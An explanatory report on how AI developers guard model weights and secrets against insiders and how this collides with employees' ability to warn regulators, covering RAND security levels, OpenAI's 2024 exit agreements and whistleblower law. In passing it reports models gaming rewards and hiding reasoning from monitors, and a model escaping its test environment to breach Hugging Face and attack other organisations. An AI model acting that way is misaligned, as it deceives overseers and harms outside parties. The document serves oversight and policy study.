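# Protecting AI Model Weights While Letting Employees Report Dangers

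## What AI companies protect and what employees want to report

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models with a program that processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's output. These numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers limit what their own staff may open, copy and send out.

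Employees are often the first to notice that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm or materially help a person to cause it. Examples include helping to build a biological weapon and breaking into computer systems. An employee who tries to warn a regulator or the public about such a capability runs into rules meant to stop thieves and spies. Such a warning is usually called whistleblowing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organisation. This definition does not clearly cover employees who report a dangerous model when nobody has broken a law.

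### Why developers guard the weights

Training an AI model costs far more than copying one. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce such a model would need the computing power, the data and the know-how. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which is the structure that engineers fix before training begins, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are now old, but the imbalance remains.

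AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to protect their model weights. RAND adds that the public has a reason too, because future models may be capable enough that their theft becomes a matter of national security.

A developer also cannot undo a leak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), once weights are available for public download, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a fault for every user at once, whereas people who hold their own copies may never install the repair. Such leaks have already happened. RAND cites a model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral, and counts at least one of them, perhaps both, among the leading models of their day. If a foreign intelligence service secretly stole the weights, the file would never appear in public, but the owner would be no more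 able to find and delete the copies.

### Four kinds of information

A warning about a model could contain the weights, algorithmic secrets, hazardous details or evidence of danger. Companies often treat all four as "confidential", but most warnings need only the evidence of danger.

An employee can report a danger without disclosing the model's weights. For example, if an employee finds that a model under test can break into a power station's control systems, the warning consists of that finding, the date and the names of the managers who know. A regulator who wants to repeat the test needs to query the model, which the company can allow without handing over the weights. RAND notes that most people who work with a model do not need to read its full weights either.

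Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's work on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that some of these methods can be explained in a few sentences. They are still very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. But suppose an employee learns that the company began a large training run before finishing the safety tests its own policy requires. To report this, the employee needs to disclose the policy's wording, the start date and the missing tests, but not the training method.

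Hazardous details are facts that would help an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the broader term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) quotes his definition and gives the exposure of trade secrets as an example, because it can damage a business. A whistleblower could do worse harm by revealing details that endanger the public. A transcript in which a model guides a tester through making a pathogen more contagious is strong proof of a dangerous capability, but it is also a set of instructions. The employee can leave the transcript behind and report how many attempts the testers made, how many the expert graders judged successful, and when management received the result.

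The remaining category is evidence of danger, such as test scores, dates, decisions and ignored warnings. Two disclosures about OpenAI consisted almost entirely of such evidence, and neither would help anyone copy or misuse a model. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised a New Yorker investigation which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". The Decoder reported the other disclosure, in which an insider said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but a member of its safety-testing team conceded that the tests had run on a compressed schedule.

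At least one large developer treats the separation as workable. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish a model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk rating while taking care to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. The promise covers what Microsoft itself publishes, and Microsoft decides what to withhold.

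What companies protect and what employees want to report cannot always be separated, because sometimes the danger comes from the training method itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, describes researchers' worries about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Mills, capable models get better at cheating for the reward, and the most advanced have shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor it. An employee who believes a new training method causes this concealment can hardly explain the worry without at least outlining the method.

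### Why employees often know first, and why the law may be silent

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes for a long time, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and they may have good commercial reasons never to release the best ones. The internal versions can be riskier than the released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request, and internal systems that can execute code and start training runs. A drug company has to send its trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, but governments and the public generally learn only what a developer chooses to tell them about a model in internal use.

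By November 2026 this gap had become a news story. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are mostly anonymous and the article contains no test results, so readers outside the companies cannot judge whether the employees are right.

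Older cases from other industries support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they first appear to. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 27 of them worked for the organisation they reported, and between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people whose reports came to nothing and people who noticed something and kept quiet. It therefore shows who speaks up in famous cases, but not how often insiders see a danger before outsiders do.

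An insider who sees a danger may find that no law forbids it. Many whistleblower statutes protect reports of legal violations, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy and create a clear risk without violating any existing law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. California's statute, SB 53, protects safety warnings only where the risk is catastrophic, and bills before Congress would go further.

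### The dispute of 2024

The problem became public through a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that it would act responsibly if it built AI that could do most human work. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and Kokotajlo refused. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which covers non-public information, a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism that is true and based only on public facts.

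Kokotajlo believed that the refusal would cost him the equity he had already vested, which TIME valued at about $2 million. He estimated, in a thread that the user simeon_c started on the web forum LessWrong, that the shares made up at least 85 per cent of what his family would otherwise have owned. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The refusal gave him only part of that freedom, because the papers he had signed on joining still bound him to confidentiality.

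In May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even admitting it existed was a breach. In two cases Vox reviewed, people had seven days to decide whether to sign. When one man declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his shares and told him instead that it could stop him from selling them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. On 23 May the company released most former employees from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also told them that it would not cancel any vested shares,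 whether or not they had signed. As worded, this promise also covered Kokotajlo.

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, among them all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton signed as well. The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems, that they have only weak duties to share it, and that broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from filling the gap. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

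1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the same recipients and to the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
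4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the third principle, the signatories concede some need for secrecy. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and most algorithmic secrets would qualify. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, imagined a company whose staff say openly among themselves that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions. That is confidential, but it reveals nothing about how the technology works, and he thought an employee should still be able to repeat it outside the company.

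The fourth principle goes further than the third. Saunders reads it as covering all confidential information related to a concern, including intellectual property, but only as a fallback and with as little disclosure as possible. In his examples, an employee acts acceptably by reporting through the anonymous channel and speaking to a journalist after a 30-day deadline passes without an answer, but commits misconduct by ignoring the channel and posting an angry thread containing intellectual property. The signatories wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public where no adequate channel existed.

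According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Saunders objected to such arrangements because the company's leaders have an incentive to bury bad news, and he wanted each concern to reach someone outside the company at the same time. The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, who wrote that safety work depends on people trusting one another to keep confidences and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". He had a point, since people may write down fewer doubts if they expect to read them in the press. But as TIME noted, his argument relies in part on the leadership behaving responsibly, and an employee considering going outside the company has usually stopped believing that it will. Kokotajlo made a more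 basic complaint to TIME, that "there are no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff".

### Where security and oversight collide

A security team wants few people to know a secret and little data to leave the network, but outside oversight requires someone beyond the company to be able to learn of a danger and check it.

Protecting model weights interferes less with employees' warnings than protecting algorithmic secrets does. The weights of a large model run to terabytes and a warning fits on a page, so a company can cap outgoing data at a volume that blocks the weights but not the warning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a transformative method can leak through an overheard phone call. Some methods can be stated in three sentences, as can a warning, so surveillance tight enough to catch the method will probably catch the warning too. The researchers' main remedy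 is to divide staff, systems and knowledge into compartments so that few people know the whole. Compartments also reduce the number of potential witnesses, because an engineer who sees one part of a project may never see the test result that ought to alarm her.

A regulator who receives only a score and a date has to take the employee's or the company's word for them. To verify the claim, the regulator may need the transcripts or access to the model, which would again risk exposing hazardous details and company secrets.

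Bommasani and colleagues think the industry's norms are still so immature that it is nowhere near the point where more openness must compromise security or trade secrets. That is surely right about the exit agreements of 2024, whose ban on criticism protected no secret that the confidentiality agreements did not already cover. It is much less clear for a test transcript that a regulator would need as proof but an attacker could use as instructions.

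## Security controls on insiders and their effect on warnings

Insider-threat controls limit, record or detect misuse of access by a company's staff and contractors. How much each control interferes with warnings depends on what it protects.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for an AI company's security comes from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. The scale has five levels, one for each class of attacker a company might have to stop.

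| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | What RAND asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nothing: insiders are outside the threat model |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Insiders are still outside the threat model, but the company logs all sensitive interactions with the weights |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access, background checks, repeated screening, a programme for reporting security risks |
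| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a programme on the US government's model, occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, weights on a completely isolated network |

A company at RAND's level 2 follows good industry practice throughout but has no real defence against its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 adds defences against both insiders and criminal hackers, because defending against either costs about the same. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5.

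The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously slow the most capable states. They disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, which probably include those that make staff wary of speaking up.

### Controls on the weights

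The simplest control is to give fewer people access, so that a spy has fewer people to bribe, threaten or fool. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of the experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

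Capping the number of people with access to the weights leaves most warnings unaffected, since they seldom depend on reading the weights. But it can hinder interpretability researchers, who study how a model reaches its answers and are among the employees most likely to notice that it is hiding something. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights, which breaks the level 3 rules. A company that enforces the caps has to build these researchers safer tools or add them to the list of people allowed access.

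Requiring approval from two people prevents an insider from acting alone. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several, including a senior executive, approve each copy of the full weights. At level 4, changes to the code that guards the weights also wait at least 24 hours so that others can object. These rules don't restrict memos. But if a company applied the same approval rule to outgoing messages, each approver could veto a memo, and one of them might be the manager whose decision it criticises.

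An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, for example, the file is 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove the whole file, which gives the security team that long to notice. By contrast, an employee's report with a few charts might be 2 megabytes, or 0.02 per cent of one day's allowance.

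The 100-day estimate is optimistic. RAND warns that a reduced or partial copy of a model may still work well, and advises companies to set their limits as though the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. On that assumption, the thief needs only ten days. Cutting the cap to 100 megabytes a day raises the time to 1,000 days, and the employee's report still uses only 2 per cent of the daily allowance.

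RAND suggests stricter limits, describing a server whose yearly output stays below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For this model, that means less than 10 gigabytes a year instead of 10 a day. Such a server might release at most 400 kilobytes an hour, but a 2-megabyte report would still get out in five hours. In practice, the employee would write the report on a laptop that has no connection to the server.

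RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers conspired, they could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of the illustrative model, so the number of accounts matters as much as the quota. The experts disagreed sharply about data limits in general. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and severely obstructed legitimate work. The limits would mostly hinder researchers who need large outputs, and would affect few people who want to report a danger.

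### Controls on what staff know and send

Limits on how much data can leave a company cannot protect algorithmic secrets, which may be no longer than a warning. RAND sees the same problem with a model's architecture, which many more people need to know and which can leave "in the mind of an engineer". To protect secrets this short, a company has to limit what its staff learn, read what they send, or investigate them afterwards, and each of these measures can also interfere with warnings.

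Under need-to-know access, staff see only the information their task requires. OpenAI did not apply this rule to most of its code, according to a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the company's practices (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The code was in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of material may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models.

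Splitting up a company's internal repository makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice a danger and report it. A company can reduce this loss by restricting training methods to a small team while letting most staff see safety findings, including test scores, missed deadlines and incident reports.

Scanning software checks outgoing emails and files for confidential markings, project names or passages from protected documents, and blocks any matches or passes them to a reviewer. It can catch an engineer who emails a training method to a rival, but also one who writes to a regulator about an unreleased model, since both messages may contain the same project name. A reviewer who works for the company the engineer is accusing may then read the message. Exempting mail to a fixed list of regulators would weaken security only slightly, provided the regulators can keep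 secrets safe, because a thief has nothing to gain by sending secrets to them.

Logs don't block a theft, but they help a company reconstruct it afterwards. From level 2 upwards, RAND recommends recording all sensitive interactions in a log that nobody can edit. At level 3, it recommends telling staff that they are monitored, to deter disloyal employees. At level 4, it recommends an alert for any interaction outside a small set of familiar patterns. Logs may also show who opened a test report shortly before a newspaper described it, and an employee who knows this may decide to keep quiet.

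Vetting is meant to find people whom a rival or a foreign state has planted, bribed or threatened. RAND's level 3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Screening doesn't block any particular message, but RAND counts disgruntled employees among the attackers and also mentions ideological ones. An engineer who has complained for a year about skipped safety tests may look like both.

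The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. RAND describes how a hostile intelligence service hides its identity and fits its story to the target's beliefs. A recruiter will talk about transparency to an employee who thinks the company should be more transparent. Someone with a genuine worry about a model could therefore give secrets to a spy they believe is a journalist or campaigner. Companies could make this less likely by telling staff how to reach real regulators. Flagging everyone who complains would help less, because a competent spy has good reason not to complain.

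After information leaks, investigators establish who had access, review the logs and question staff. An investigation may catch a spy before the next theft, but it cannot stop a warning that has already reached a regulator. It affects later warnings, because other employees see what happened to the person who sent the first one. RAND suggests telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, and adds that having them sign a statement about this appears to increase compliance. Employees who sign are unlikely to know whether copying a test report for a regulator counts as tampering unless this is written in the statement.

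### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI's published policies include most of these controls in outline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logging for the weights of unreleased models. *Strengthening cyber resilience* adds controls on outgoing data and an insider-risk programme. Outsiders cannot learn from a phrase such as "multi-party approval" how many people have access or who approves it. The framework also names "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, so the company, at least in its written policy, counts warnings from staff as part of its defences.

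Anthropic has been more explicit about the insiders it does not try to stop. Its ASL-3 Security Standard sets out protections against the theft of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

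The standard therefore left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. This is defensible if the main worry is a small terrorist group with nobody inside the company. But a company whose standard leaves out such insiders falls short of level 3 on RAND's scale in this respect.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and sets out a much more ambitious plan for monitoring. It wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, every leading developer be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe.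 That would mean restricting or monitoring everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

A human security team can read only a sample of what staff write, whereas AI can read all of it. Whether the AI would flag an engineer drafting a complaint depends on what Anthropic tells it to look for, and "concerning behavior by insiders" could mean many things. The same logs could also support a complaint. Anthropic plans to search them for training that departs from its public document on how its models should behave, and to publish noteworthy findings, which at least one outside expert would review. If the company had skipped a step, a whistleblower would not have to take evidence out of the company, because the record would already exist. Controls on a chief executive similarly require that alerts go to someone the chief executive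 cannot overrule.

### Monitoring and the exemption for whistleblowers

There is little direct evidence that monitoring silences staff at AI companies, partly because people who keep quiet leave no record. The anonymous signatures on the *Right to Warn* letter suggest fear of retaliation, but they do not show that logging or scanning caused it.

In 2012 The New York Times reported that the US Food and Drug Administration, while looking for the source of a leak about medical devices, had secretly captured thousands of emails that a group of its own scientists sent to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe devices. The agency considered some of these messages leaks, but complaining to Congress is also an ordinary way for federal employees to report wrongdoing.

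Federal rules on insider threats try to exclude lawful whistleblowing. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in 2011, after the WikiLeaks disclosures, to better protect classified information on government networks. The order created a national task force on insider threats, and it forbids programmes under it from trying to deter, detect or mitigate lawful disclosures that whistleblower statutes protect.

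The ban on detection is the hardest part to carry out, because software that scans every message must examine a protected one to recognise it, and by then the agency may already know who wrote it. The exemption also covers only disclosures that the underlying statutes protect, so it does not protect an official who gives classified documents to a newspaper.

For companies at level 4, RAND recommends an insider-threat programme at least as strong as the National Insider Threat Policy, which the government issued under that order. But the order binds federal agencies, so an AI company that copies the monitoring does not automatically take on the exemption. The company would have to write an exemption into its own policy and decide which reports it should cover, since many warnings about dangerous models fall outside any whistleblower statute.

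### The security warnings OpenAI ignored

Warnings from staff are often part of security. RAND's level 3 includes a programme through which staff can easily report any security risk to the leadership, who then investigate. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At level 4, staff also get instructions for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Even a very strict security standard therefore gives staff a way around management. It applies to theft of the weights, and a company could extend it to dangerous models.

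OpenAI received many internal warnings about its security and, by several accounts, did too little about them. Staff raised concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

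Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board in April but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. The breach still worried employees, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, who thought it had implications for national security.

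The most serious warning came in 2026, when two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, the models breached Hugging Face and attacked other organisations as well.

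The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the account does not depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI's own technical report supports part of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The monitoring the two employees wanted might not have prevented the attack, but it would have addressed the right weakness.

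Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had initially disregarded them too. They said they had found bugs that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. Flaws like these endanger whistleblowers as well as secrets, because an intruder who can read staff messages can also read a confidential complaint.

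OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. By then it had also begun to give security a higher priority. In August, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers in November. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned in April, doubted that such priorities would last, because he thought the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

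At RAND's level 4, a company classes important details of its weight security as sensitive and tells staff not to discuss them outside secure places. This is sensible, since a list of weaknesses helps an attacker, but it means that an employee who takes a warning about weak security outside the company is disclosing a secret, and whistleblower laws differ on whether they protect this. The two emails suggest how to limit the harm. A regulator who reads that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its tests knows what to ask, but a hacker would learn very little of use from it.

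### The recording device

OpenAI also had reason to worry about its own staff. On 30 September 2026, it found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI used its own models to trace the device, put a camera in the room and called in the FBI. The FBI said the camera recorded one of the company's engineers coming in and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and OpenAI dismissed him.

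The criminal complaint alleges that he had been near the room about six times in September without permission to use it, and that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, he had also searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

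Cameras, locked rooms and searches for unauthorised devices can stop a hidden microphone, which no limit on outbound data would have done. These measures do almost nothing to prevent an employee from sending a written warning. If every insider attack relied on hidden devices, companies could tighten security without much loss to oversight.

In 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the indictment, he moved trade secrets about AI from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China. To catch a transfer like that, a company has to monitor the files its engineers send out, and this is also the control most likely to catch a whistleblower.

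In both cases, the authorities described an insider who sought trade secrets or private conversations, and neither case centered on stolen weights. Data limits alone are therefore less likely to settle the conflict. A company has good reason to scan what its engineers send out, but it should decide in advance which warnings the scanners must let through.

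## What whistleblower law lets an employee reveal, and to whom

A company may dismiss or otherwise punish an employee who reports a dangerous model, and it may sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. Whistleblower statutes deal mainly with the punishment. They forbid retaliation for a report that qualifies as a protected disclosure, which depends on its subject, who receives it and whether the employee's belief is reasonable. Other rules often determine whether she may include confidential material.

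### California: SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the think tank LawAI, explains that any employee may report a violation of law, including of SB 53 itself, because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already covers such reports. But only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law.

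Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how many people this includes. LawAI points out that a harmful theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

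The danger must also be very large. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but LawAI worries that people will keep quiet if they have to estimate the death toll of something that has never happened.

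The two employees who told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models show how hard this test is to meet. If they had taken the warning to California's Attorney General, the law would have protected them only if they were covered employees and had reasonable cause to believe that an unmonitored model could cause a disaster on that scale. The models later breached Hugging Face, which was serious, but a court might well doubt that 50 lives or a billion dollars had been at stake.

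SB 53 might have given the two employees an easier route. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework promised the monitoring they found missing, the lapse would violate state law, and any employee could report it. This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described, in which a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. But it applies only to promises the company has made, so a company can reduce its obligations by writing a vaguer framework.

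A covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list, as FindLaw reproduces it, omits journalists, outside evaluators, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, to which companies must report critical safety incidents. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee's report of a lawful danger could therefore be fully protected but go to an official with no clear power to act on it.

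SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that stops a covered employee from giving qualifying information to these recipients. The section refers to "information" and does not mention copying documents. The general statute, Section 1102.5, lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, though a separate provision lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. A covered employee who has to outline a training method to explain why it is dangerous is therefore better protected than a colleague who relies on the general statute.

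An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the threat of a private lawsuit probably deters companies more.

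### New York: danger without a death toll

New York protects more people and more kinds of warning. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has covered current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry. They may report a violation of law, or anything the employer does that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), by Ganz and Koch, who work on whistleblower policy for two non-profit organisations, recommends New York's standard over California's for laws on AI. The RAISE Act, the AI safety statute that New York's governor signed in December 2025, creates further duties, and an employee could report a breach of them under section 740.

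The employee may report to a supervisor or a "public body", a term that includes members of Congress and state legislatures, regulators, prosecutors and courts. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects her supervisor to conceal or destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not act. If the two OpenAI employees had worked in New York, their emails to the executives would probably have met the notice requirement. They would still have had to argue that a model loose on other companies' computers endangers public health or safety, because section 740 does not list national security or damage to property.

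New York's Section 740 has no rule on trade secrets or confidential documents, so an employee there has to look to federal law for one. An employee in San Francisco normally cannot choose New York's statute, even if it suits her better.

### The bills before Congress

The broadest American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. Neither version has become law.

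The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors in any state. They could report two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

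The first category would help employees who warn that a company guards its weights badly, since the company might treat that warning as a leak. In a separate comment on the bill, LawAI considers the bill's most important feature to be its coverage of dangers that break no law.

Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to act. Journalists and outside evaluators are again not on the list. A person who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, could ask for a jury trial in federal court. A person who won would be reinstated and receive double back pay.

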